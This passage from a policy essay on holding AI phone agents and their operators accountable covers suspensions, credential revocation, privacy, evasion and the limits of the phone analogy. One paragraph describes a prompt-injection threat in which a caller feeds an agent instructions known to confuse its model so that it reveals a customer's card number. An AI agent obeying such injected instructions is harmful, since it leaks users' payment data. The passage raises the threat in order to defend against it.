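A phone company that refuses all of a platform's traffic blocks legitimate callers, such as clinics, along with fraudsters. This makes sense when most of the platform's customers are breaking the law, or when the platform ignores complaints. In other cases it is better for the platform to suspend only the offending account, knowing that phone companies may refuse all its traffic if it doesn't.

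Stopping abuse quickly matters more with AI agents than with human callers, because software can make many calls at once. An agent that makes 30,000 calls a day would make about 2.4 million in the 81 days it took the Philadelphia police to learn about the false tip, but only 30,000 if the platform suspended it after one day.

Acting that fast will sometimes hurt an honest operator. A temporary suspension is easier to justify than closing an account, because the clinic can explain itself and resume its calls the next day. A suspension could also block outgoing calls while still letting patients call in. The credential system should make similar distinctions. Pothapala and colleagues treat a revoked credential as hostile but an expired one as a probable oversight, so the phone only withholds its "verified" mark when a credential has expired. They also record revocations on the main Ethereum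 blockchain instead of a cheaper add-on network, so that a delay by the one company running that network can't keep a revoked credential in use.

### Privacy, cost and evasion

Requiring agents to have a known operator could expose people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. Someone might use an agent to ask a women's shelter about a bed or to report an employer to a newspaper. The trusted intermediary that Chan and colleagues consider could keep such a person's name private. A public register could also list only businesses and high-volume callers. Both measures would protect people's identities from those they call, but not from a government that demands their names.

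Vetting creates a collection of sensitive data. A platform that vets the clinic holds identity documents alongside recordings and a list of patients, so a leak could do more harm than a leak of phone records. Outside firms could check the documents and give the platform only the result, but someone still has to keep the operator's name so that investigators can identify it.

Hashing data doesn't always keep it private. Pothapala and colleagues store phone numbers as hashes in their public registry, and acknowledge that anyone can recover a number by trying every possibility. There are ten billion ten-digit combinations, so a computer that tests 100 million a second would finish in 100 seconds.

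Identifiers could also help people attack agents. If a caller's credential shows that it is an AI agent and names its model, the person who answers can try instructions known to confuse that model, perhaps to make it reveal the diner's card number. That is a good reason to hide the model's name and version from strangers. The case for hiding the operator's name is weaker, because it is what most people need to know and helps an attacker much less. A person talking to an agent may also work out that it is software without being told.

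Small operators will find any of this harder than large ones. ACMA's *Small businesses and community groups urged to act before SMS changes* (2026) warned that customers might ignore or delete texts labeled "Unverified", so a club that missed the announcement could lose touch with its members. To address this, the regulator made phone companies contact their business customers and help them register. Platforms could do the same for AI agents, since they already have most of the details needed for registration. But phone companies in Australia can offer sender names only to organizations with an Australian business number, which an informal neighborhood group may not have.

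A determined fraudster can avoid platforms and model developers by running an openly available model on their own computer. No developer can then cut off the fraudster's access, and no platform has a copy of the instructions. But the fraudster still needs a phone company to reach ordinary phones, so the phone company's duties remain. Vetting by platforms would probably push some fraudsters toward this option, which would make their work harder and leave phone companies with fewer unvetted callers to examine.

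A US court may be unable to collect money from a foreign operator. Regulators can instead apply the rules to the first US company that serves the operator, as they do with gateway providers, and require a deposit before the first call. Neither measure identifies a foreign fraudster who has set up an American company.

### Where the phone analogy fails

Phone companies have one network to protect, while an agent can use many channels. The clinic's agent might call a patient, send a text, write an email and fill in an insurer's web form in one morning. The Philadelphia tip and the visa applications went through websites, so nothing in the phone system would have applied to them. If only phone calls required an accountable operator, fraudsters could move to other channels, as some robocallers may have done when they switched to texts.

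Agents are also easy to copy. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an operator can run the same model and instructions thousands of times at once, and that outsiders can't tell the copies apart without something like a key stored in hardware. Software accounts already far outnumber human accounts, by 144 to 1 at companies according to one analysis they cite. Revoking one copy's identifier would therefore achieve little. Revoking the permission that all the copies share, or suspending the operator's account, is more effective.

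Phone numbers are limited in supply, and a caller has to get one from somebody, so phone companies have a chance to ask questions, though they often don't. Anyone can create an identifier for an agent for free. Registration fees, deposits and checks on business names would make new identities more expensive, but a government or a group of platforms would have to impose them.

Tracing a call also reveals less when an AI agent made it. A traditional robocall plays the same recording to everyone, so one example is good evidence about the whole campaign. An AI agent's conversations vary from call to call, and even an agent with honest instructions can say something false, as the Philadelphia case shows. An investigator who traces one bad call can't tell from that call alone whether the operator planned a fraud. The platform's copy of the instructions and a sample of other calls would settle most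 such cases, so it matters that platforms keep these records.

Agents may be easier to control than phone calls in one respect. The FCC's register lists thousands of phone companies, but a few platforms may end up carrying most AI agents. Users of ChatGPT and Muse can already hand their calls to the same service, CALL-E. A small number of platforms could agree on vetting standards and warn one another about a suspended operator within minutes, but they would also have a lot of power over who can use an agent. A phone company could hardly threaten to refuse the largest platform's traffic if thousands of clinics relied on that platform to reach patients.
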